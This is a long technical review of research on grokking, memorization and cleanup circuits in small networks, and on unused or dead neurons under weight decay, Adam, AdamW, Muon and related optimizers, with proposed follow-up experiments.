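| Total | 5 | 2.59 | 1.40 |

With frequency 14 alone, the network could hardly tell 112 from 7. The five together separate them clearly.

This formula accounts for 95% of the variance in the network's logits. Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, used the same method with three or four key frequencies each, but the frequencies differed from run to run.

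### Memorization, circuit formation and cleanup

Nanda and colleagues tracked the two circuits through training with two measures. For the restricted loss, they deleted everything from the logits except the key frequencies and a constant, to measure how well the general circuit would do alone. For the excluded loss, they deleted only the key frequencies and measured the loss on the training pairs. Memorized answers follow no regular pattern, so they should spread thinly over all frequencies and survive the deletion of the five key ones. The excluded loss therefore indicates how well the network could still fit its training data by memory.

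In the main run, memorization lasted until about epoch 1,400. The training loss and the excluded loss fell together, while the test loss and the restricted loss stayed high. The general circuit formed between epochs 1,400 and 9,400. The excluded loss rose while the training loss stayed flat, because the general circuit was gradually replacing the memorizing circuit on the training data. The restricted loss began to fall, but the test loss did not, because the memorizing circuit was still adding large wrong scores to the output on unseen pairs. During this period, deleting all but the key frequencies already improved the network's accuracy.

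Cleanup ran from epoch 9,400 to 14,000. The test loss dropped suddenly, the sum of the squared weights fell sharply, and the embedding became concentrated on a few frequencies. Over 4,600 epochs, weight decay can shrink an unsupported weight to about 1% of its size, so the phase lasted roughly as long as expected from passive shrinkage. The other four runs also finished memorizing by about epoch 1,400, but their later phases began and ended at different times.

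The memorizing circuit is not quite a vestige when cleanup begins, because it still slightly lowers the training loss. The loss here is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct answer. It never reaches zero, so any circuit that raises the correct answer's score on the training pairs still reduces it a little. But once the general circuit has made the loss tiny, the gradient that supports the memorizing circuit becomes too weak to offset weight decay, and the circuit shrinks despite its small remaining benefit.

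A component learned early can also keep a small function permanently. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained a small network to combine rearrangements of five objects, of which there are 120. Around epoch 250 it learned to track whether a rearrangement takes an even or an odd number of swaps, which rules out half the possible answers. Around epoch 50,000 it learned a second circuit that can identify the answer by itself. Even then, removing the first circuit's output from the neurons raised the loss nearly 400-fold, from 0.0000024 to 0.0009. Removing the second circuit raised it far more, to 7.55, and someone who looked only at accuracy could easily mistake the first circuit for a vestige.

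### What is left after cleanup

At the end of training, the main network in the modular addition study had a test loss of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, which corresponds to giving the correct answer a probability of about 99.99998%. Nanda and colleagues then deleted every Fourier component of the logits outside the key frequencies, which cut the loss by 70%, to 7.24 × 10⁻⁸. The same deletion cut the loss by 70 to 74% in the four other runs. The components that remained outside the key frequencies after cleanup therefore made the output slightly worse on average, although the effect was far too small to change the answers.

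This residue could be what remains of the memorizing circuit, or it could be an imperfection of the general one. A ReLU neuron cannot multiply two cosines exactly, so its output includes unwanted terms, such as ones that depend on *a* alone. Chughtai and colleagues suspect this cause in their network, where about 12% of the variance in most neurons did not fit the general method and removing it made no difference. In the addition network, keeping only the terms of the neurons' activations that the general method needs reduced the loss by 77%. That is consistent with imperfect multiplication, but removing the other terms would also delete any memorized answers stored in those neurons.

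The losses reported after deleting the residue were also measured on pairs outside the training set, which gradient descent does not respond to. A remnant of memorization should raise the test loss while still lowering the training loss. It would be more informative to delete the residue and measure the loss on the training pairs alone. If that loss rose, the memorizing circuit would still be working on a very small scale and so would not be a vestige.

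The timing counts against a true vestige. Training continued for 26,000 steps after cleanup ended, or more than 37 half-lives at these settings. Weight decay alone would have shrunk an unsupported weight by a factor of about 200 billion. Whatever remained at epoch 40,000 must therefore have had some support from the gradient or have lost its use very late. Errors of the general circuit would persist because they come from weights that the circuit needs, which the gradient maintains.

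The same reasoning applies to a second leftover. The embedding of the main network had six frequencies of significant size, but later layers made much use of only five. In the weights that lead from the neurons to the logits, everything outside those five frequencies made up less than 0.55% of the total size, so almost nothing of the sixth reached the output. The sixth frequency looks like a typical vestige, a part of the input that an abandoned circuit once used.

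The sixth frequency is more likely to provide a small but steady benefit, perhaps one that an analysis of the logits does not pick up, than to be a useless remnant. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) note in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* that networks typically settle on the frequencies that happened to be largest in the random starting weights, so the sixth could have started large without ever becoming part of a working circuit. But weight decay should have erased such a frequency long before epoch 40,000, along with any that the network stopped using during cleanup. For more than a third of its embedding weights to survive, an abandoned frequency would have to have lost its use in the last thousand steps or so. Random sampling of examples cannot have kept the weights up either, since every step used the full training set.

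Nanda and colleagues deleted each frequency from the logits separately, and only the key ones mattered. But a frequency that doesn't matter in the logits could still matter in the embedding, because other layers could combine it with something else. The decisive experiment would remove the sixth frequency from the embedding at a series of checkpoints and measure the training loss. If the frequency was abandoned, removing it would raise the loss around the time the circuit forms but not at the end of training. If it was a runner-up, removing it would never raise the loss, and if it still has a small use, removing it would raise the loss slightly even at epoch 40,000. The checkpoints are public, and Nanda and colleagues already tracked the effect of removing each of the five key frequencies from the logits over the course of training.

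The parts of a network outside its key components are sometimes useful. Chughtai and colleagues repeated the deletion of these parts on seven tasks with two kinds of network, averaging over four runs of each. The loss fell in eight of the fourteen combinations and rose in six. For addition modulo 113, it rose from 0.000016 to 0.0069 in a simple network of neurons and from 0.00000027 to 0.021 in a transformer. A single bad run could dominate an average of four, or the cutoff for a "key" component may have excluded a weak frequency that the network was using. Either way, networks that have grokked do not generally show the 70% improvement.

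### Circuit efficiency

Weight decay shrinks all weights by the same proportion, but Varma and colleagues argue that it favors the general circuit over the memorizing one because the general circuit is more efficient, meaning that it produces larger logits for the same total size of weights. Once a network answers every training example correctly, larger logits still lower the loss, but they require larger weights, which decay shrinks. The more efficient circuit gains more from the pressure to lower the loss and loses less to decay.

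A memorizing circuit has to store every additional example, so its efficiency falls as the training set grows, while the efficiency of the general circuit stays the same because it already handles new examples. The two should therefore be equally efficient at some critical training set size. To check this, Varma and colleagues trained some networks on random labels, which can only be memorized, and others on so much data that the general method produced over 95% of the logits. As the training set grew, the memorizing networks needed larger weights to produce the same logits, while the general ones did not. Efficiency also varied greatly with the random starting weights, and the most efficient memorizing networks were more efficient than the general ones.

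The theory leaves open whether the less efficient circuit disappears completely. Varma and colleagues study a simplified model in which a general circuit of strength w_g and a memorizing circuit of strength w_m produce the same logits on the training data. The quantity to minimize is

L(w_g + w_m) + (α/2) [(w_g^(1/κ) P_g)² + (w_m^(1/κ) P_m)²].

Here L is the training loss, α is the strength of the decay, and P_g and P_m are the weight sizes that the circuits need at strength 1. Multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by c^κ. If κ is 2 or more, the best solution gives the less efficient circuit zero strength. If κ is below 2, both circuits remain, each with strength proportional to its P^(−2κ/(2−κ)).

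In one simulation, Varma and colleagues set κ = 1.2 and made the memorizing circuit need twice the weight size. The exponent is then −3, so in the best solution the memorizing circuit keeps an eighth of the general circuit's strength. More training would not remove it. The remnant is not a vestige, because it contributes to the network's output, and splitting the output between the two circuits keeps the total squared weight down, as in Musat's two-weight example.

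In an idealized ReLU network, κ equals the number of layers, which suggests that real networks should drop the memorizing circuit entirely. In the experiments, however, networks seemed to use both circuits. As the training set grew, the ratio between the two circuits' contributions to the correct logit changed smoothly over six orders of magnitude.

The theory also led to two new predictions. One was that a network trained on a dataset near the critical size might generalize late and only partly, which Varma and colleagues call semi-grokking. They trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 of the 12,769 pairs, and at least six ended in this state. One reached 83% test accuracy. Another network, trained on 1,532 pairs, stayed near 55% for ten million epochs before it generalized fully. At the study's standard settings, that plateau lasted more than 14,000 half-lives, so training must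 have been maintaining the memorizing circuit throughout.

The second prediction is ungrokking, in which a network that has generalized goes back to memorizing if it continues training on a subset of the data smaller than the critical size. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all the pairs until they answered every one correctly, then continued with a small part of the same data. Below a certain subset size, test accuracy fell almost to zero while training accuracy stayed at 100%. The threshold hardly depended on the strength of weight decay, as the theory predicts, and the effect also appeared in other arithmetic and group tasks. No new examples had displaced the old ones, and the general circuit was still correct on every input, but memorizing a few hundred answers now required a smaller weight norm. Weight decay can therefore remove either circuit, depending on the data.

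The critical size depends on the network's starting weights. Networks that started from random weights needed around 2,000 pairs to reach a test accuracy of about 70%, but networks that had grokked first needed only 800 to 1,000. The method of measuring the two circuits also underestimates how much of the memorizing circuit remains. Varma and colleagues attribute to memorization whatever part of the logits does not fit the general method. On the training pairs, both circuits raise the logits of the same answers, so some of the memorizing circuit's output is counted as the general circuit's. In one run, the memorizing circuit's score for the correct answers was near zero by epoch 4,000, yet the test loss continued to fall. Varma and colleagues infer that cleanup was still removing the circuit's wrong scores on unseen pairs.

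### Weight decay absent, too strong or switched off

Nanda and colleagues' modular addition network did not grok without weight decay. The excluded loss stayed low, so apparently no general circuit formed to replace the memorizing circuit, which was therefore not a leftover. Decay can also be too weak for the task. With addition modulo 53, which has only 2,809 pairs to memorize, networks never generalized at a coefficient of 1 but did at 5. Nanda and colleagues write that stronger decay makes grokking faster, but the average times printed beside that statement show the opposite (3,000 epochs at a coefficient of 0.3 and 20,000 at 3) and may have been swapped.

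Grokking does not require weight decay. Earlier experiments produced it without any, though more slowly, so Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete. They suspect that gradient descent itself has a similar but weaker bias. Nanda and colleagues also obtained grokking with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons at each training step.

The dropout networks give some idea of what generalization looks like without cleanup by weight decay. The Gini coefficient measures how unevenly the embedding is spread across frequencies, from 0 when all are equally large to near 1 when a few dominate. It was between 0.55 and 0.80 in the networks with weight decay, but only 0.19 to 0.26 in those with dropout, even though some of the dropout networks had test losses below 10⁻⁸. Their embeddings thus kept sizable components at many frequencies after the networks had solved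 the task. Not all of these components are necessarily idle, since dropout encourages redundancy and these networks used up to nine key frequencies.

Too much weight decay destroys the general circuit too. In *To Grok or Not to Grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained networks on addition modulo 97 with a learning rate of 0.01 and a decay coefficient of 20. With these settings, a weight that receives no gradient halves in under four steps. Test accuracy rose to 100% and then fell to chance as all the weights collapsed. This happened only with adaptive optimizers and with certain activation functions, such as the square function, for which the gradients shrink along with the weights and cannot rebuild them.

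In *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge*, Xu (2026) changed the decay after grokking, using a different task. A two-layer transformer with about 150,000 weights read a string of brackets and reported at each position how many were still open. It trained on only 50 strings. Xu then continued training from a checkpoint after grokking, with four different decay coefficients. The last column of the table gives the share of the variance in bracket depth that a simple linear formula could recover from the network's activations.

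| Decay coefficient | Test accuracy | Size of all weights (norm) | Depth recoverable by a linear formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (switched off) | 0.973 | 40.4 | 0.987 |
| 0.5 | 0.972 | 17.7 | 0.898 |
| 1 (unchanged) | 0.982 | 15.3 | 0.851 |
| 2 | 0.985 | 14.3 | 0.709 |

Accuracy was only 0.009 lower with weight decay switched off than with it unchanged, and slightly lower still with it halved. The general solution therefore persisted without decay. Meanwhile, the weights grew to more than two and a half times their size, so large weights after grokking are not by themselves evidence that memorization has survived. However, decay changed how the network stored the bracket depth. A small neural network could recover about 99% of the variance in depth under all four settings, but the linear formula recovered less as decay increased.

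Xu's experiment did not separate the memorizing circuit from the general one, so it cannot show whether a memorizing circuit grew back when decay stopped. It also began after the transition to generalization. Switching decay off just before cleanup, around epoch 9,000 in the modular addition run, would be more informative. By then the general circuit is nearly complete and the memorizing circuit is still there, and without decay, little would remove it. If the theory is right, the network would keep a large and almost useless memorizing circuit.

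### Memorization that training still needs

Researchers can also force a network to go on memorizing by training it on wrong answers. Doshi and colleagues trained networks on half of all pairs modulo 97 and replaced 35% of the training labels with random ones. No general rule can produce those labels, so a network has to memorize them to fit them. Without weight decay, a network of 500 neurons fitted nearly all the corrupted labels and still answered nearly all the test pairs correctly.

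To find out which neurons did what, they measured how strongly each neuron's weights concentrated on one frequency. If u₁, u₂, … are the Fourier components of a neuron's weights, the inverse participation ratio is

IPR = Σ|uᵢ|⁴ / (Σ|uᵢ|²)².

The inverse participation ratio of a neuron's Fourier components equals 1 if a single component holds all the weight and 1/97 if all 97 are equal. The neurons fell into two groups, one with low ratios and one with high ratios. When Doshi and colleagues deleted neurons one at a time, starting with the lowest ratios, accuracy on the corrupted labels fell while test accuracy stayed high. Deleting from the high end had the opposite effect.

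The low-IPR neurons lower the training loss, and training keeps them for that reason, so they are not vestiges. Someone who measured only test accuracy would mistake them for useless leftovers.

Strong weight decay removed the memorizing neurons even though they were still lowering the loss, because that benefit was smaller than the penalty on their weights. With a decay coefficient of 15, test accuracy reached 100% while training accuracy settled near 65%, the share of training labels that were correct. Doshi and colleagues found that networks regularized this way first fitted all the labels and then rather suddenly unlearned the corrupted ones. A component's disappearance during training is therefore not evidence that it had become useless.

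Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained ReLU networks on addition modulo 113 with up to 80% of the labels wrong. Training ran for 200,000 epochs with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay coefficient of 0.1. Over that time, decay alone would halve a weight almost 29 times, enough to erase any weight that the loss did not maintain. The networks retained the memorized labels because the loss depended on them, and at the highest noise levels memorization largely overrode the correct rule in the networks' answers.

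The network still contained the rule. Liu and Lu kept only the strongest frequency in each neuron's outgoing weights and the same frequency in its incoming weights, and discarded the rest. The filtered network reached near-perfect test accuracy even when 80% of the training labels were wrong. The discarded part, run on its own, kept most of the ability to reproduce the wrong labels. The split is not exact, because a ReLU network's output is not the sum of the two parts' outputs. The method also requires knowing in advance that the rule is periodic.

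Deleting whole neurons recovered far less test accuracy than filtering every neuron. Liu and Lu ranked neurons by IPR or by the largest contribution each could make to the output, and kept the best-scoring group. This improved test accuracy somewhat, mainly when few labels were wrong. Many neurons evidently held parts of both the rule and the memorized data. A search that removes one neuron at a time could therefore miss remnants of memorization, because each removal would also damage the general circuit. The modular addition studies found their residues by deleting frequencies, which are spread across neurons.

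The closest thing to a vestige in these experiments comes from networks with batch normalization, which gives each neuron its own learned gain. Doshi and colleagues found that such networks could generalize fully without reproducing the corrupted labels, yet still contain about as many low-IPR neurons as networks without normalization. Training had lowered these neurons' gains but left their weights in place. If the neurons had fitted the corrupted labels earlier in the run, they would be remnants of the memorizing circuit. Deleting them at a checkpoint where the network still reproduced the corrupted labels, and again at the end of training, would test this. The finding may also be specific to small networks, since transformers and three-layer networks with batch normalization generalized but still memorized the corrupted labels.

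## Experiments that change the optimizer and count unused neurons

A neuron may fall out of use because the task does not need it or because of how the optimizer updates it. To tell which, researchers can change how the neurons are updated, keep the task, data and starting weights the same, and count the unused neurons again. Sager and colleagues did this with their small network for addition modulo 31, in which about 84 of the 256 neurons in the first hidden layer end up nearly unused.

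### Giving every neuron an equally large gradient

The network has two hidden layers of 256 ReLU neurons each. It trains on 60% of the 961 pairs of numbers and uses all of these training pairs at every step. The optimizer is Adam, with the learning rate and the coupled weight decay coefficient both set to 0.001. The network fits the training pairs within about 100 epochs and reaches 95% test accuracy between epochs 1,250 and 1,500.

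The participation ratio measures how evenly a layer's outgoing weights are spread over its neurons. If aⱼ is the length of neuron j's outgoing weight vector and n is the number of neurons, then

PR = (a₁ + … + aₙ)² / (n (a₁² + … + aₙ²)).

In a layer of four neurons, lengths of 1, 1, 1 and 1 give a ratio of 16/16 = 1. Lengths of 1, 1, 0 and 0 give 4/8 = 0.5, and lengths of 3, 1, 0 and 0 give 16/40 = 0.4. Multiplying the ratio by n gives the effective number of neurons, which is 4, 2 and 1.6 in these examples. In the addition network the ratio is about 0.60, or 154 effective neurons. That is fewer than the 172 neurons above the threshold for "nearly unused", because those 172 also differ in length.

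Sager and colleagues call the length of the gradient of a neuron's incoming weights its credit. In ordinary training some neurons get much more credit than others, and those with little credit end up with small outgoing weights. Credit equalization removes the difference. If gⱼ is neuron j's gradient and ḡ is the average length of the layer's gradients, Adam receives

g̃ⱼ = (gⱼ / ‖gⱼ‖) × ((1 − β)‖gⱼ‖ + βḡ)

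instead of gⱼ. At β = 0 nothing changes, and at β = 1 all nonzero gradients have the same length. Each gradient keeps its direction, and a gradient of zero stays zero.

With full equalization, the effective number of neurons rose from about 154 to 254 of 256, and no neurons remained nearly unused. Setting β to 0.25 was enough to eliminate them. The training loss stayed within a few percent of its earlier value, while test accuracy fell from 99.8% to 97.6%. The difference in effective neurons was larger in wider networks. With 2,048 neurons per layer, ordinary training produced 332 effective neurons and equalized training produced 2,046.

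Outgoing weights alone can be misleading, so Sager and colleagues also computed the ratio from two measures of what the neurons do. By the first, which scales each neuron's outgoing weights by its average activation, the ratio rose from 0.34 to 0.81. By the second, the change in the correct answer's score when a neuron is removed, it rose from 0.42 to 0.80. The work was therefore spread more evenly across neurons, though less evenly than the outgoing weights alone suggest.

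Both networks use the Fourier algorithm, which adds the two numbers as angles. When Sager and colleagues fitted the algorithm's formula to the logits on the training pairs, the formula alone gave the right answer for every test pair in both networks, but it accounted for only 57% of the variance in the ordinary network's logits and 42% in the equalized network's. The equalized network also depended on more frequencies. Keeping only the eight strongest left test accuracy at 97% in the ordinary network and 86% in the equalized one. Some of the additional neurons may therefore carry additional frequencies, and not just spread the same computation over more neurons.

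The clearest evidence against the task as the cause comes from runs in which Sager and colleagues fixed an unequal set of gradient lengths in advance and assigned them to neurons at random. The final participation ratio was close to the imposed one. An imposed ratio of 0.60 produced 0.64, and 0.80 produced 0.82. In another run, they kept the unequal lengths of ordinary training but shuffled them among the neurons at every step, and the final ratio was 0.99. A neuron thus shrinks if its gradient stays small for a long time, even when the gradient's size is unrelated to the neuron's usefulness.

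### What the gradient has to outweigh

The length of the gradient matters even though Adam rescales gradients, because Adam rescales coupled decay along with the gradient, and this preserves the ratio between them. Sager and colleagues propose that, in general, a neuron stays in use when its gradient is large relative to the part of its update that does not come from the gradient.

They tested this by scaling the gradient and the decay separately. In the table, s is the factor by which full equalization multiplies a given neuron's gradient.

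| Gradient | Decay term | Participation ratio | Nearly unused neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | 0.606 | 84 |
| Multiplied by s | Unchanged | 0.993 | 0 |
| Unchanged | Divided by s | 0.993 | 0 |
| Multiplied by s | Multiplied by s | 0.574 | 92 |

Weakening the decay on neurons with small gradients reduced the number of unused neurons as much as strengthening their gradients did. In the last row, all the gradients have the same length, but each neuron's ratio of gradient to decay is the same as in ordinary training, and the unused neurons reappear.

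The same condition covers two other ways neurons fall out of use. One involves ε, the tiny constant in the denominator of Adam's update. In a transformer with 4,096 MLP neurons, trained with AdamW, the gradients eventually became so small that √v̂ was 200 to 1,000 times smaller than ε. Adam then divides by ε, which is the same for every neuron, instead of the gradient's size. Neurons with smaller gradients therefore take smaller steps, while weight decay shrinks them as fast as the others. The participation ratio rose from 0.61 to 0.98 when Sager and colleagues adjusted ε for each neuron.

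The condition explains this case only in part. Equalizing the gradients while holding each neuron's ratio of gradient to ε fixed should have left the participation ratio near 0.61, but it rose to 0.82. The problem arose only because weight decay was applied to the normalization layers' parameters. Most current training programs exempt those parameters, and with that exemption the participation ratio was 0.82 without any intervention.

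The remaining way neurons become unused is through decay of the trainable per-neuron gains in normalization layers. With layer normalization after the first hidden layer of the addition network, 231 of the 256 neurons ended up nearly unused. A gain without normalization had the same effect, so the gain is responsible. About 26 neurons stayed in use in these networks whether the layer had 64, 256 or 1,024. Language models usually normalize the residual stream rather than individual MLP neurons, so their MLP neurons do not have such gains.

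Sager and colleagues also removed neurons from each network one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal did the least damage, until test accuracy fell below 95%. To stay above that threshold, the network with gains needed 24 neurons, the ordinary network 70 and the equalized one 155. Both explanations for unused neurons are therefore partly right. Addition modulo 31 doesn't require most of the 256 neurons, and the optimizer determines whether the dispensable ones shrink.

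AdamW is the important case for language models, and the participation ratio is misleading here. Under AdamW the ratio in the addition network was about 0.93, as the condition predicts, because decoupled decay does not shrink neurons with small gradients more than others. But the same pruning procedure cut the AdamW network down to 77 neurons, hardly more than the 70 needed under coupled decay. The dispensable neurons still had full-sized weights, so counting neurons with small weights would find almost no surplus, even though more than two thirds of the layer can be removed with a loss of about four points of accuracy.

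Sager and colleagues also tried eight other optimizers. Seven of them, including Muon, gave ratios between 0.47 and 0.61. Only Nero, which normalizes each neuron's gradient separately, spread the computation over nearly the whole layer (0.99). But Nero ran without weight decay, while the other seven used coupled decay, so this comparison alone cannot show whether the normalization or the lack of weight decay made the difference.

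### Unused neurons that can return to use

The timing suggests that the unused neurons could be remnants of memorization. The participation ratio was 0.997 when the network first fitted its training pairs, fell to between 0.59 and 0.67 by the time the network generalized, and changed by at most 0.05 after that. The neurons shrank during the grokking delay, while the general circuit was replacing the memorizing one.

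An untrained layer would also have a ratio of about 0.998, because each neuron starts with 256 random outgoing weights and the lengths of these vectors are very similar. A ratio of 0.997 therefore does not show that all 256 neurons helped to memorize. To find out whether the unused neurons are vestiges, one would have to ablate them at epoch 100 and see whether training accuracy falls.

The unused neurons are not dead. When Sager and colleagues switched on credit equalization after the network had grokked, the participation ratio rose from 0.60 to above 0.95 within 300 epochs, and test accuracy stayed above 98%. Equalization leaves a zero gradient at zero, so the neurons that recovered must still have been firing on some inputs. Switching equalization off in another network took effect much more slowly. The ratio fell from 0.99 to 0.67 over 30,000 epochs and was still falling at the end.

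The nearly unused neurons can be useful when the task changes. Sager and colleagues took networks trained on addition and trained them further on other tasks. The table gives the number of epochs needed to reach 90% test accuracy on the new task.

| Starting point | Subtraction | Addition with scrambled answer labels | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 652 | 560 | 1,940 |
| Same network without its nearly unused neurons | 1,204 | 452 | 2,324 |
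| Equalized network | 1,480 | 464 | 1,988 |
| New network | 1,300 | 1,308 | 1,148 |

Subtraction uses the same frequencies as addition but combines them differently, so it requires new hidden neurons. The ordinary network learned subtraction more than twice as fast as the equalized one. Removing its nearly unused neurons left test accuracy on addition at 99.6% but nearly doubled the time it needed to learn subtraction. This slowdown accounts for about two thirds of its advantage over the equalized network. With scrambled labels, only the last layer has to change, and the nearly unused neurons made no consistent difference. Multiplication does not use the frequencies of addition, and every pretrained network learned it more slowly than a new one.

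Sager and colleagues deleted random neurons from the equalized and ordinary networks, from none to 80% of the layer, and averaged the test accuracy over that range. The average was 77% for the equalized network and 67% for the ordinary one. When they deleted the neurons with the largest outgoing weights first, the averages were 58% and 33%. The ordinary network did better when they deleted those with the smallest weights first. It stayed above 90% accuracy until 62% of its neurons were gone, and the equalized network only until 20% were.

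The nearly unused neurons in the addition network act as a reserve, although nothing in the training on addition rewarded keeping one. They would look useless in an ablation test on addition alone, because their value shows only when the network is trained on a related task.

### Dormant neurons when the task keeps changing

Studies of networks that face a changing task have usually found the opposite, that inactive neurons accompany slower learning. In reinforcement learning, a network learns from rewards for its actions, and its training data change as its behavior changes. *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) introduced the term "dormant" for neurons whose average activation is very low compared with the rest of their layer. The number of dormant neurons grew during training on video games and simulated robot control. When the network made more updates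 for each new piece of experience, the number grew faster and performance dropped. In the robot tasks, removing the dormant neurons every 200,000 steps did not affect performance.

*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024) extended the finding to long sequences of tasks. After enough tasks, standard networks were hardly better than shallow networks at learning new ones, and many of their neurons were dormant or had become similar to one another. Continual backpropagation, which keeps resetting little-used neurons, preserved the ability to learn.

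The contrast with the addition network probably arises because a dead ReLU neuron receives no gradient, so training on a new task cannot bring it back into use. The nearly unused neurons in the addition network have small outgoing weights but still respond to inputs, so they receive a gradient and training on a new task can strengthen them.

Dormancy is also only part of the problem. Robine, Höftmann and Harmeling (2026), in *Load Balancing Neurons*, measured each neuron's firing rate, the share of inputs on which it is active. They trained a small image classifier on a long series of tasks, each of which required it to distinguish two kinds of image. Under standard training, most firing rates fell towards zero as accuracy declined. But a neuron that fires on almost every input is also of little use, because it rarely cuts off its weighted sum and so does little that a linear function could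 not.

One method that resets dormant neurons largely eliminated the silent neurons in this series of tasks, but many other neurons then fired almost all the time, and accuracy was lower than with the other remedies. In a second experiment, where the network had to learn more and more classes, the same method did worse than no remedy. Robine and colleagues instead adjust each neuron's threshold during training to keep its firing rate within a target range, which did at least as well as the reset methods. *SingularClip* (2026) lists two further causes of lost plasticity that do not involve silent neurons: gradients from earlier tasks can conflict with the current task, and as the weights grow, each step becomes smaller relative to them.

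*Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) compares dormant neurons under different optimizers on the same tasks, a control that most counts of dormant neurons lack. With PPO, a common gradient-based reinforcement learning method, the share of dormant neurons rose from task to task in every setting with ReLU neurons. The share stayed flat under evolutionary methods, which try random changes to the weights and favor the ones that work, and it matched the share in an untrained network of the same shape. Since the tasks were the same, the growth came from the way PPO changes the weights. The match with the untrained network also means that some dormant neurons in a trained network may have been dormant before training began.

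The choice of optimizer can also affect how much a network deteriorates as it learns new tasks. Jin and Li trained small networks on a series of 800 tasks with images similar to handwritten digits. With Adam, the accuracy of ordinary networks fell from 94% to 91% over the series, but with plain SGD they deteriorated little.

### Coupled decay and AdamW in a small language model

To test whether the credit condition holds outside toy tasks, Sager and colleagues trained a language model with 30 million parameters on 393 million tokens of simple children's stories. With coupled decay, 24% of its MLP neurons were nearly unused after training, including about half of those in the first two of its six blocks. Adjusting the decay to each neuron's gradient reduced the overall share to 1.3%, and using AdamW instead reduced it to 0.9%.

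Adjusting the decay lowered the loss on new text in every run, from 1.378 to 1.367 on average, so the model made some use of the recovered neurons. In modular addition, by contrast, spreading the work over more neurons slightly reduced test accuracy. AdamW reached a lower loss still (1.330), but it changes the decay on all the weights, so the improvement may not come from the extra neurons. In one control, equalizing the gradients while holding each neuron's ratio of gradient to decay fixed should have left the share at 24%, but the share rose to 31%, perhaps because estimates from small batches are noisy.

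The figure of 0.9% for AdamW is weak evidence that nearly all the neurons were needed. The run lasted 24,000 steps, with a learning rate that peaked at 0.002 and then fell. If the AdamW runs used the same schedule and the rate fell to near zero, their decay coefficient of 0.1 would leave a weight that never received a gradient at about 9% of its starting size. A weight that lost its gradient a quarter of the way through would keep about 28% of its size at that point. Unless the weights of other neurons grew a great deal, most neurons that fell out of use during the run would stay above the threshold of a tenth of the average. Pruning in the modular addition experiments also showed that AdamW left many dispensable neurons at full size. Pruning the language model in the same way would show how many neurons it can do without.

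### Neuron death under Muon

Muon can leave neurons unused for a different reason, which *Aurora* (Dewulf, Pai and colleagues, 2026) traces to the shape of the weight matrices. Muon averages recent gradients of a weight matrix into a matrix M = UΣVᵀ, where U and V describe the independent directions of M and Σ holds their strengths. It then uses UVᵀ as the update, which sets all the strengths to 1.

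Each row of an MLP layer's incoming weight matrix belongs to one neuron. The squared length of that neuron's row in UVᵀ is its leverage, which determines how large an update the neuron gets. If the matrix has m rows and n columns, the leverages add up to n, so their average is n/m.

A small example shows why the shape matters. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two inputs, and the rows of M are (1, 0) and (0, 0.01). Muon turns them into (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the neuron with the weak gradient gets an update as large as the other's. Now suppose the layer has three neurons, with rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.01, 0). Both directions already have a strength of about 1, so Muon leaves the matrix almost unchanged. The third neuron's update remains a hundred times smaller than the others', and its leverage is 0.0001.

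The same holds in general for tall matrices, which have more rows than columns. If a neuron's row in M has length δ and the weakest direction of M has strength σ, the neuron's leverage is at most δ²/σ². In a square matrix with no direction of zero strength, every leverage is 1, so small gradients cannot stay small. But language models usually have several times as many MLP neurons as residual stream dimensions, so their incoming weight matrices are tall.

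A neuron that gets small updates learns slowly and contributes little to the output, so its gradient stays small. Dewulf and colleagues suspect that its outgoing weights then also receive little gradient. Adam suffers less from this problem because it rescales each weight's update separately.

Dewulf and colleagues trained language models with 340 million and 1.1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. Under Muon, the distribution of leverages had two peaks, one near the average of n/m and the other near zero. After some early instability, the distribution hardly changed, and the neurons with the lowest leverage never recovered. These neurons stopped learning so early that they had little chance to become useful, so most are probably closer to neurons that never worked than to vestiges.

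Dewulf and colleagues call the neurons in the lower peak dead, but they define death by persistently small gradients and updates, not by output. A neuron that has finished learning could meet that definition and still be useful. They also report such neurons in two released models trained with Muon, including some with low leverage but large activations.

The mechanism resembles the credit condition, because weight decay acts at full strength on a neuron whose updates are tiny. Sager and colleagues trained their addition network with Muon, but they used coupled weight decay, which also produces unused neurons under other optimizers.

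### Row normalization and what it leaves open

If small rows in the update cause the problem, giving all rows the same length should solve it. Dewulf and colleagues did this for only the tall matrices in a variant of Muon called U-NorMuon. The peak near zero disappeared, and the 340-million-parameter model's loss on new text fell from 2.591 to 2.561. An earlier method, NorMuon, normalizes the rows of every matrix and reached 2.577. Normalizing only the tall matrices gave most of the best results in their comparisons, which fits the leverage explanation.

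When the rows of a tall matrix are rescaled, the directions of the update no longer all have a strength of 1. Dewulf and colleagues therefore developed Aurora, an optimizer that alternates between the two requirements until the update nearly satisfies both. At 1.1 billion parameters, the model trained with Aurora averaged 57.2% on eight standard tests, compared with 56.0% for Muon. Most of the difference came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, on which the Aurora model scored 38.8% and the Muon model 29.7%.

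It is unclear how much of this improvement comes from having fewer dead neurons. U-NorMuon also prevented neuron death in every experiment, but at 1.1 billion parameters it averaged 55.5%, slightly below plain Muon, and scored 29.1% on MMLU. If dead neurons were the main problem, U-NorMuon should have gained about as much as Aurora did.

Zhang and Lin (2026), in *The Row Normalization Puzzle in Muon*, give a further reason to separate the two effects. They prove that row normalization can slow training by a factor as large as the number of rows. In their example, one neuron has a much larger gradient than the others, so giving every neuron an update of the same size turns the step away from the gradient. With 100 neurons, the cosine of the angle between the step and the gradient is only about 0.2, whereas Muon's own update points exactly along the gradient. In their experiments, NorMuon was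 slower than Muon on artificial problems of this type but faster in training language models. Balanced updates are therefore not an advantage in themselves, and the theory does not yet explain why they help language models.

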